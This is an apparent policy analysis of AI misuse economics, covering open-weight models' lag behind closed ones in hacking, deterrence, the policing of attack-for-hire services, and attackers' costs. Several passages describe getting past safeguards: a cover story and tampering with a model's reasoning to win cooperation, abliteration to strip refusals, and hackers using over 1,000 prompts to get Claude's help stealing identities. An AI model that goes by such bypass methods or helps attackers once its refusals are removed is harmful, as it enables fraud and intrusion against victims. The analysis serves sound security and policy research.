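Protected models are still better at longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical. OpenAI's safeguards can therefore be a real obstacle to an attacker who needs that extra ability.

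### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who can wait may soon be able to use an open-weight model instead of the protected one. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, has measured how quickly open-weight models catch up. He compares the date when a developer published a model's weights with the earlier date when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score of 337 some 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

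The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a single figure can be misleading. Most of the models Raschka tracked were between two and six months behind at release.

Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using its own hacking tests, put the same model only about four months behind.

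In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the evidence from the simulated attacks weaker because it has fewer of them.

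The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may overstate what an open-weight model can do on an unfamiliar task. Attackers care only whether a model can do their particular task, and average results can't establish that.

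Running the model can also be expensive. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that a setup Mozilla lists uses at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost $7,680 a day. Models that fit on a single server score noticeably lower.

Most attackers would therefore rent time from a company that runs the model for many customers. Renting can be very cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the Claude models whose performance it matched. But a hosting company can see its customers' requests and could add its own classifiers and bans. An attacker who wants both privacy and the best open-weight model has to pay for the hardware.

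### What a few months buy

A lag gives defenders time to use a new ability before most attackers have it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially restricted it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that August. On a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The head start for this kind of work lasted between four and five months.

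How much a head start helps depends on how quickly defenders can finish their repairs. If open-weight models take L months to catch up and the repairs take D months, then

**months of exposure avoided = the smaller of L and D**

The table uses a head start of five months and assumes that defenders start work immediately.

| System | Months to repair | Exposure with no head start | Exposure with a head start |
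|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 | 1 month | None |
| Company server | 6 | 6 months | 1 month |
| Factory equipment that its owner rarely updates | 120 | 120 months | 115 months |

The head start protects the browser completely but barely helps the factory. It leads to no repairs if safeguards also keep defenders from using the model. It does little against scams, because no patch can stop people from trusting a convincing message. An attacker with no deadline can wait until the head start ends, although this still delays the harm.

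Security fixes can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows where the flaw was, so the attacker doesn't need a model that can find it. Defenders who use a head start to find flaws therefore also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

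In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting Mythos had become pointless because freely available models were catching up. This was premature, since the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July matched Claude models from the previous November and February, not Mythos Preview. By September the argument was much stronger for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had released more capable versions of Mythos by then. Restrictions make sense for capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and providers should reconsider them as those models improve.

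### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's researchers openly made a malicious request. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that a simple cover story got the model to cooperate 64% of the time, and that tampering with its written reasoning raised this to 92%.

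The researchers also used abliteration, a technique that finds the internal signal linked to refusing and removes it without retraining the model. The altered model cooperated in every case. On two of three sets of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one and about 2% on the other, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. An attacker who uses abliteration therefore faces almost no jailbreak tax.

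Few attackers would have to do this work themselves, because several developers published altered copies within days of the model's release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay may have postponed misuse, but it didn't make the safeguards hard to remove. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous, but other testers reached similar conclusions. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got the same result with GLM-5.2 on hacking and sensitive biology.

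Criminals were using uncensored models well before GLM-5.3. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, published in August 2025, examined 17,104 models on the hosting site Hugging Face and identified 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers used a program to infer this from how the models were related to one another and to their training data. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. About a third of the uncensored models had also spread to other hosting sites, so removing one from Hugging Face may not remove it from circulation.

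The study found 52 web applications and 229 open-source programs built on these models. Some offered help with hacking or malicious code, but many provided erotic role-play or uncensored chat. One application, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Download figures are weaker evidence of criminal use. The most popular model on the list had over 19 million downloads, but it was a general-purpose base model that never had safeguards, and most people probably downloaded it for ordinary reasons.

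### Making open weights costly to modify

Some researchers try to build safeguards into a model's weights that are hard to remove. They measure this tamper resistance by how much further training it takes to restore the dangerous ability. Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps. TAR, a method that trains a model to resist later modification, withstood hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters.

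Deep Ignorance, a 2025 method, removes dangerous material from the data before a model is trained on it. Models with about 7 billion parameters trained this way withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. That was a big advance, but the computing for those 10,000 steps probably cost only about $200. The attacker also needs suitable data and some engineering skill, although AI agents can increasingly do the engineering.

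The cost of removing a model's safeguards also has an upper limit, since nobody would pay more than it costs to train an equivalent model from scratch. The true limit may be much lower, because an attacker needs only the part of the training that matters for the attack.

Both costs fall over time. Hardware has been delivering about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. Together they reduce costs by a factor of 4.2 a year, though progress in algorithms is hard to predict. If g is the yearly factor and the safeguard has to cost at least B to remove after t years, removing it today must cost

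**B × g^t**

For the cost of removing a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, it must be about $27,000 today if only hardware improves, and about $741,000 if algorithms improve too. The safeguard in Deep Ignorance would have to be between 137 and 3,700 times as expensive to undo as it is now.

Larger models might be harder to modify. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a safeguard that costs $200 to remove from a 7-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000 to remove from one with 700 billion. After three years, that would fall to about $7,300 with hardware progress alone, or $270 with both hardware and algorithmic progress. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the cost may rise more slowly than size.

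Even a perfect safeguard would lose value as training gets cheaper. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If training costs fall at the faster rate, an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 to train after a little over three years. Hardware progress alone would take almost 14 years to bring the cost that low. Someone who can pay for a laboratory and staff may not care about either sum, so tamper resistance mainly gains time against people with small budgets.

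Moonshot has tried data filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said that removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and knowledge of how computers work, which a company can't remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

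The reduction could matter more in a long attack. If an attack needs ten steps in a row, each as difficult as the test and independent of the others, the chance of completing all ten falls from 37% to 12%. An attacker who can retry failed steps would lose much less. Anyone who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can also try GLM-5.3, which its developer trained specifically to find vulnerabilities.

### Who pays for the weakest provider

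Safeguards make Moonshot's model slightly worse at security work for honest customers, but they benefit the public only if attackers have no equally good substitute. Every provider faces a version of this problem. Suppose three companies offer models that suit criminals equally well, and strong safeguards would cost each company $50 million a year. The safeguards would prevent $300 million of harm, but only if all three companies adopted them, because criminals would otherwise move to one that hadn't.

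A company that acts alone spends $50 million and prevents no harm. If all three act, they spend $150 million and prevent $300 million in harm. But even after two have acted, the third may refuse. Its $50 million would prevent the entire $300 million in harm, but most of that harm falls on other people. If the company would bear 5% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would be spending $50 million to save $15 million.

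Because attackers can switch to a less protected model, there is a case for an enforced minimum standard across companies. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that attackers can't reliably use known or easily discovered versions of a set of common jailbreaks to get practical help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues say companies can meet it with published defences that several developers already use, such as separate checks on requests, reasoning and answers. A company that is behind would therefore have to pay for engineering and computation, but not for new research.

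The standard is deliberately low and, like FAR.AI's tests, doesn't cover adaptive attacks. It also can't do much about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the separate checks. If every hosted model met the standard, attackers would switch to the best open-weight model, so the standard would make the most difference for tasks that open-weight models still can't do.

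Governments could extend minimum standards to releasing model weights. Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones because nobody can recall the copies afterward. But strict rules could deprive honest users of models to run privately, adapt to their own work and study for safety research. One country's rules also may not bind developers in another, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Companies that host these models for paying customers may be easier to regulate than everyone who downloads them.

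### Does everyone switch?

The argument so far assumes that attackers who leave one model move to the next best one. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have found that it is often partial. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Of 574 observations in these studies, 26% showed some displacement, and 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places or offences targeted. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller comparison, the measures tended to prevent more crime than they displaced to nearby areas.

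Partial displacement can leave a safeguard with substantial value. If d is the share of attackers who switch and r is how much harm they do with the alternative, relative to the original model, then

**share of harm prevented = 1 − d × r**

If 70% of attackers switch to a model that lets them do 60% as much harm, the safeguard prevents 58% of the harm. If 95% switch to one that lets them do 95% as much, it prevents only about 10%.

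Displacement is likely to be greater in software than in burglary. A burglar who finds new locks on a familiar street has to travel, learn another area and risk being noticed, while someone using an AI model can change providers in minutes. For a business like the platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, and later to more permissive models, d is probably close to 1.

Other attackers may search less thoroughly for an alternative model. The Las Vegas bomber used ChatGPT, a familiar product, although open-weight models were already available. People also trade jailbreaks of hosted models even though uncensored models are free, which suggests that many of them find the free ones less capable or less convenient. Safeguards could deter some of these people even when a determined attacker would have an adequate alternative.

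Other providers could use the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to measure displacement. Attackers lost access for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour, so providers could check whether suspected hacking on their services rose during the suspension and fell when Fable 5 returned. They would need to separate attackers from the honest security researchers who lost access at the same time, and they would miss anyone who moved to a privately run open-weight model. Still, this comparison would give a better estimate of d than studies of locks and street lighting can.

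## Why anonymous attackers are hard to punish

The decision rule has one term for punishment, pF, which is the chance of punishment per use multiplied by the penalty. It comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats a criminal as someone weighing a gamble:

**expected satisfaction = (1 − p) × U(Y) + p × U(Y − F)**

Y is the income from the crime, and U converts money into satisfaction. If every dollar matters equally to the offender, the decision depends only on Y − pF, and the expected penalty, pF, deters in the same way as a price. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100,000 penalty adds $10 to the expected cost of each use.

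The imaginary criminal makes $750 per use before the risk of punishment and could make $400 another way, so an expected penalty of $10 is too small to change the criminal's choice. The expected penalty would have to exceed $350, which would take a penalty of more than $3.5 million or a chance of punishment more than 35 times as high.

In the simple version of the model, doubling the chance of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling its severity, F. A harsher law costs less than more police, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, concludes that the certainty of being caught matters much more than the severity of the punishment. One likely reason is that people care less about the distant future. For someone who discounts each year by 10%, doubling a prison sentence from 10 to 20 years makes it only about 39% worse, while doubling the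 chance of prison doubles the expected penalty. People also act on the risk they perceive, so an attacker who has never heard of anyone going to prison for misusing AI may treat p as zero, in which case raising F won't deter them.

### From a flagged account to a penalty

Several things have to happen before an attacker pays any penalty beyond losing an account. The chances below are invented.

| Step | Chance | How anonymity interferes |
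|---|---|---|
| The provider flags the misuse and investigates | 5% | The attacker may spread the work over many accounts |
| Investigators link the account to a person | 10% | False details and rented accounts lead to someone else |
| Police can reach that person | 40% | Investigators may not know which country to ask for help |
| The evidence proves a crime | 25% | Prosecutors must show who was typing and what they intended |
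| Prosecutors take the case and win | 20% | A case with no clear suspect competes badly for staff |

Multiplying the five chances gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of punishment. Even if investigators could identify every user, that chance would rise only to 1 in 1,000 and the expected penalty to $100. Doubling the chance at every step would multiply the expected penalty by 32, to $320, which is slightly too low to deter the imaginary criminal.

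A provider can know a lot about what an attacker did without knowing who the attacker is. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that reached ChatGPT from China through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. One group's prompts used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution the group's members worked for.

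Even when investigators identify an attacker, that person may live in a country that won't arrest or extradite them. Distance also slows a case. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with defrauding companies of $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* reports that one faces extradition from London. According to The Insider's *В США обвинили троих мужчин в краже $129 млн у компаний*, the alleged fraud began in July 2024, and police in Spain and the UK arrested the men between June and September 2026. Few victims of AI misuse lose enough money to justify two years of work in three countries.

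Prosecutors then have to prove a crime, which generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains. Jailbreaking a model may involve neither. IT Brew notes that breaking a provider's policies can be legal, even when it makes other misconduct easier. If someone pays for an account, jailbreaks the model out of curiosity and does nothing with the answer, the provider can close the account for breaking its terms, but the user may not have broken any law.

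Recent criminal cases fit this pattern because the charges concern what people allegedly did with a model. The charges in the $129 million case include fraud, identity theft and money laundering. In Japan, a 15-year-old faces charges of business obstruction over an attack on the entertainment company Bandai Namco Filmworks that deleted more than 46,000 accounts. The teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the attack software, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026).

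A provider can sometimes lead to a prosecution by reporting a user to police. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Florida police about alleged threats in a user's conversation with Claude, which led to charges. The chat was the alleged evidence, and police could link it to someone within their jurisdiction. A hacker who uses a stolen account from another continent is much harder to identify and arrest.

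### What happens after a ban

In the cases described in their threat reports, providers usually respond by banning accounts, sometimes after the damage is done. In a case made public in early 2026, hackers sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts to get past its safeguards and stole 195 million identities from Mexican government systems. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by banning the accounts involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026). If the hackers faced no other consequences, the bans cost them only the price of new accounts.

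Many banned attackers try again. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says that large scam centres very often try to restart after being disrupted, with a few changes to avoid detection. When WhatsApp banned one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned. Anthropic also saw the operator of the covert platform for life scientists come back within days.

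Some attackers do think about punishment. At a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, some workers asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. OpenAI doesn't say whether the answer made any of them stop.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also trying to stop banned users from returning. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the company banned the accounts of a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. In October it banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed nearly 100 articles under invented journalists' names. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI passed information on both operations to the authorities, but CNA's *Russian fake think-tank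 with real employees exposed* notes that the company didn't identify who was ultimately behind them.

Such reports are weak evidence of how often bans succeed. A provider knows about the attackers it catches again, but it can't easily tell whether the others gave up, returned unnoticed or moved to another company's model.

### Deterrence without a culprit

Political scientists have had a similar debate about cyberattacks between states. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence is not a credible strategy in cyberspace, where rivals are in constant contact and most attacks are too small to justify retaliation. They think a state should continually disrupt its opponents instead of threatening to respond later.

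Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) argues that deterrence includes entanglement and norms as well as punishment and denial. Entanglement discourages an attacker who depends on the victim and would be hurt by the damage. Norms discourage attacks that would ruin the attacker's reputation. Nye also treats attribution as a matter of degree, since a government can act on evidence that would not convince a court.

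Entanglement and reputation deter only attackers who have something to lose. The Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude have customers and investors who may care about the accusation. A person behind a rented account has no public reputation to lose and can get the same model through another reseller. Norms can still influence anonymous people who don't want to think of themselves as criminals, and police have tested this on a group that resembles the customers of jailbreak sellers.

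### Police action against attacks for hire

A booter is a website that charges customers, usually $10 to $20 a month, to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need little skill, and many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police in several countries have arrested operators, seized websites and warned customers, which makes booters one of the best-studied examples of policing large numbers of anonymous offenders.

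In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers to count attacks. Booters sent traffic to victims through these computers without knowing they were decoys. The researchers modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays. They then compared the periods when attacks fell well below the expected level with the dates of police actions.

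In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two later waves of website seizures, using the same kind of model and four separate sets of attack records. They also logged visits to the seized sites, which police had redirected to a warning page. The table's last column is the fall in attacks multiplied by its duration, so a 30% fall lasting ten weeks counts as three weeks of attacks prevented.

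| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Second sentencing of one creator of the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
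| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains and arrest seven people, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | – |

Neither study had a control group, so other events may explain some of the falls in attacks. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit. Collier and colleagues are also cautious about the large fall after the Mirai sentencing, because other disruptions happened at about the same time. They found that court cases had no consistent effect.

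The most successful action on this measure was the closure of the forum's booter section, which the owner shut after a phone call with an FBI agent, without any seizure. Customers lost the main place where they compared services. Closing Webstresser, by contrast, left customers with plenty of other sites, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

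Many sellers return as quickly as banned AI users do. Of the 48 booters in the December 2022 wave, 25 came back, typically within a day. All of those in the May 2023 wave came back, typically within two days. The sites that returned after the first wave had 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. But the total number of attacks recovered, so customers must have found other services or methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters themselves reported, survived both waves.

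### Changing what anonymous users believe

The UK's National Crime Agency used a cheaper measure to reach people the police couldn't identify. From December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK addresses stopped growing while attacks on US addresses continued to rise. Growth in the UK resumed within a few months of the campaign's end.

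Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by correcting users' widespread belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal, rather than by changing how they weighed the risks. The adverts did not make anyone easier to catch. By 2023, though, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on a hacking forum where most members had dismissed the police as incompetent five years earlier.

Before the first wave of seizures, the National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which received about 7,000 visits in two months and warned people who registered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that their larger purpose was to undermine trust in the market, since any new booter might belong to the police. Fake sellers of jailbreaks or cheap AI accounts could have a similar effect, because customers who type criminal plans into an unknown reseller's website have good reason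 to worry about who will read them.

Warnings about jailbreaking would be harder to write than warnings about booters, because an advert can truthfully say that flooding someone's connection is illegal, but not that every jailbreak is a crime. It would have to warn about fraud or hacking instead, and people who commit those crimes generally know they are illegal. Booters may also be unusually sensitive to publicity. Collier and colleagues cite research on online drug markets, where widely reported prison sentences appeared to increase sales.

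### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried to punish sellers of jailbroken AI through the civil courts. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people it associates with a network it calls Storm-2139. The network used stolen customer credentials to reach AI services, got around their safeguards and resold access. Buyers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

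The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the network speculated about one another's identities and emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, posted that February, named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company withheld the names of two suspects in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing referrals to police in the US and abroad.

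Stolen credentials made Microsoft's case much easier to bring than one about jailbreaking alone. The proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used other customers' credentials to break into Microsoft's computers. Three of the seven users being sued apparently made nothing that violated Microsoft's terms, but are still defendants because of how they got in. The complaint also cites a law against circumventing technical protections. It is less clear whether that law would apply to someone who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account.

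In the complaint, Microsoft also argues that a Virginia court has jurisdiction over the defendants because they used ".org" and ".net" web addresses, which organisations based in the state manage, and an Amazon server located there. The court may have little hope of collecting damages from someone in Iran, but it can order an American company to hand over a web address, even if the defendants haven't been identified. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two defendants known only as John Does 1 and 2.

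Microsoft describes the members' reaction as a powerful deterrent, but it hasn't published figures on misuse before and after the lawsuit. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* mentions arrests or prison sentences in some of its other cases, but lists only domain seizures for this one. The customers have had the least to fear. One email to the lawyers claimed that a single proxy service had more than 3,500 users. The complaint lists seven customers, identified only by alias or number, who would be about 0.2% of that total.

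### Resellers, payment services and toolmakers

Intermediaries are easier to punish than their customers because they have to advertise, take payments and keep a service running. They also handle many more uses. Suppose each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the person responsible, who then has to stop and pay $100,000. On average, that happens after 10,000 uses. By then, a criminal who earns $750 per use has made $7.5 million, so the penalty hardly matters. A reseller who earns $1 per use has made only $10,000 and ends up losing $90,000.

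Some intermediaries have been punished or disrupted. Microsoft seized 240 domains in November 2024 from a group that sold ready-made kits for stealing passwords, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced the group's members to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. After Microsoft acted against Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%, though Microsoft doesn't say for how long.

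Payment services can also put pressure on sellers without knowing who the customers are. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, only 11% of customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators, and closing accounts does less harm to sellers who already take cryptocurrency.

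Determined sellers can also get past identity checks. internetcases' *Computer Crime* summarises a May 2026 ruling on a group that sold digital certificates to make malicious software look as if it came from a trustworthy company. The group used forged government IDs and shell companies. Microsoft revoked more than 200 of the group's certificates in October 2025, but the group carried on, and Microsoft went to court to seize the group's domain.

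Police action works best against services that attackers need continuously. Customers of a reseller or booter lose access when its servers go offline. A jailbreak is text, so buyers keep their copies after police arrest the seller, and only the provider can make the jailbreak stop working. Police action therefore raises A, the cost of accounts, more effectively than S, the search cost.

### The cost to lawful anonymous users

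Requiring all users to prove who they are could make attackers easier to punish, but it would also affect people with lawful reasons to stay anonymous, such as a worker who wants advice before reporting an employer's crimes, or a dissident whose government has agents abroad. They would have to trust the provider, its contractors and every government that can demand their records. Some would stop asking for help, and they would not be counted as false positives because they would never appear in the data.

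Requiring identification can also give attackers new identities to use. The Mexican theft shows how many records one break-in can expose. A thief could use such records to open accounts in other people's names, and police would then have a victim's name instead of the attacker's.

Verified access also disadvantages people who can't qualify for it. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow argues that small and foreign companies are the most likely to miss out on the best security tools, although they are often the least able to protect themselves. Surnow proposes that AI companies or trusted third parties scan these companies' networks for them. The companies would learn about their weaknesses without using the model directly, so the provider would have fewer accounts to guard.

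Identifying users also makes a banned account harder to replace, but the anonymous identifiers proposed by Friedman and Resnick would do that without revealing anyone's name. Names are needed only for punishment, and they accomplish little if police can't reach the offender or prove a crime. Collecting them is therefore easiest to justify for a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, where police in many countries would treat a report as urgent.

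Governments could instead hold the provider responsible for what its users do. Surnow describes this area of US law as unsettled, with cases against OpenAI still in progress. Surnow also compares AI companies to gun manufacturers, which are generally not liable for shootings unless they knowingly break the rules on sales. Providers are much easier to find than their anonymous users, and liability would give providers a stronger reason to prevent misuse. It would also give them a reason to demand identification from everyone, including people with harmless requests.

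## Which attackers give up when costs rise

So far the decision rule has described one imaginary criminal. Real attackers value success differently and have different alternatives, so the same rise in cost stops some of them and not others. Call the most that an attacker would pay to get past a safeguard their margin. For a criminal who cares only about money, it is the gain from using the model minus the gain from the best alternative. If a safeguard adds a cost of c, everyone with a margin below c gives up, and

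**remaining harm = number of attackers with a margin above c × average harm each of them does**

### The same rise in cost for two populations

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a new safeguard adds $400 to the cost of each attempt. There are two groups of attackers. The first is 1,000 fraudsters whose margins are spread evenly from $0 to $500, and the second is five people who want to kill as many people as possible and would each spend their entire savings of $20,000 on it.

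| | Fraudsters | Would-be mass killers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers before the change | 1,000 | 5 |
| Expected harm per attacker | $5,000 | $10 million (a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster) |
| Expected harm before the change | $5 million | $50 million |
| Attackers after the change | 200 | 5 |
| Expected harm after the change | $1 million | $50 million |

The safeguard stops 80% of the attackers but prevents only 7% of the expected harm, so a provider that judged it by the fall in attempts would greatly overestimate its benefit.

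The table may overstate the safeguard's effect even for fraud, because it counts the same harm for every fraudster. If harm is proportional to margin, the 200 who stay caused 36% of the original harm, so $1.8 million remains instead of $1 million.

Higher costs can still stop the five killers, but only if they are more than the killers can afford. None of them could afford a search that cost $347,000, the value of all the time that testers spent on Anthropic's final classifier system. A safeguard can also prevent harm by making attempts fail, even if nobody gives up. Halving each killer's chance of success would prevent $25 million of expected harm.

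Estimates of real criminals' margins are rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a worked example with ten ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Each group makes 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of harm, or about $102 million a year in total. As a check, the researchers estimate the criminals' earnings. A ten-member group would collect $2.1 million in ransoms, or perhaps $150,000 per member after costs, compared with a salary of about $30,000 for a Russian cybersecurity professional.

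On those figures, each member's margin is $120,000 a year, which comes to $6,000 per attack for the whole group. A safeguard that added $400 to each attack would make little difference to them. But the researchers note that the same income would be ordinary for a security professional in western Europe or the US. Someone with that alternative has a margin close to zero and might give up after a small rise in cost.

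### Why most weak targets go unharmed

Many people use poor passwords and ignore security advice, yet most of them seem to come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) suggests that this is because an attack on many people must be profitable on average, after paying for the failed attempts. A single weakness that would let an attacker rob someone is therefore not enough to make that person worth attacking. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

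Suppose it takes $5 of work to find out the name of each person's dog, and the name opens one account in 10,000, which holds $2,000. The attacker takes in an average of 20 cents per person and so loses $4.80 on each. The owner of that account is safe because the attacker can't cheaply tell which account it is. If AI can find each name for 3 cents, the attacker makes an average of 17 cents per person, and the owner is no longer protected.

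Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, distinguishes attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Sending a spam email to twice as many people adds very little cost, but an attack that takes effort for each victim doubles in cost when the number of victims doubles. Herley put spear phishing, which uses information about the recipient to make a fraudulent message convincing, in the second group. These attackers have to choose their targets well. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, they must find signs that are about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else.

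*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of slides on Herley's work, illustrates the difference with a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. For that amount, someone who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach only 386 people. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues used AI to produce tailored emails for about 3 cents each. At that price, $2,800 pays for about 93,000 emails, enough to reach about 240 times as many people as the manual attacker but far fewer than the spammer.

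The researchers sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, compared with 10.0% for those tailored by AI and 24.2% for those tailored by people. AI tailoring cost about 49 cents for each extra click. Tailoring by hand would cost about $36 for each extra click if each email took an hour of minimum-wage work.

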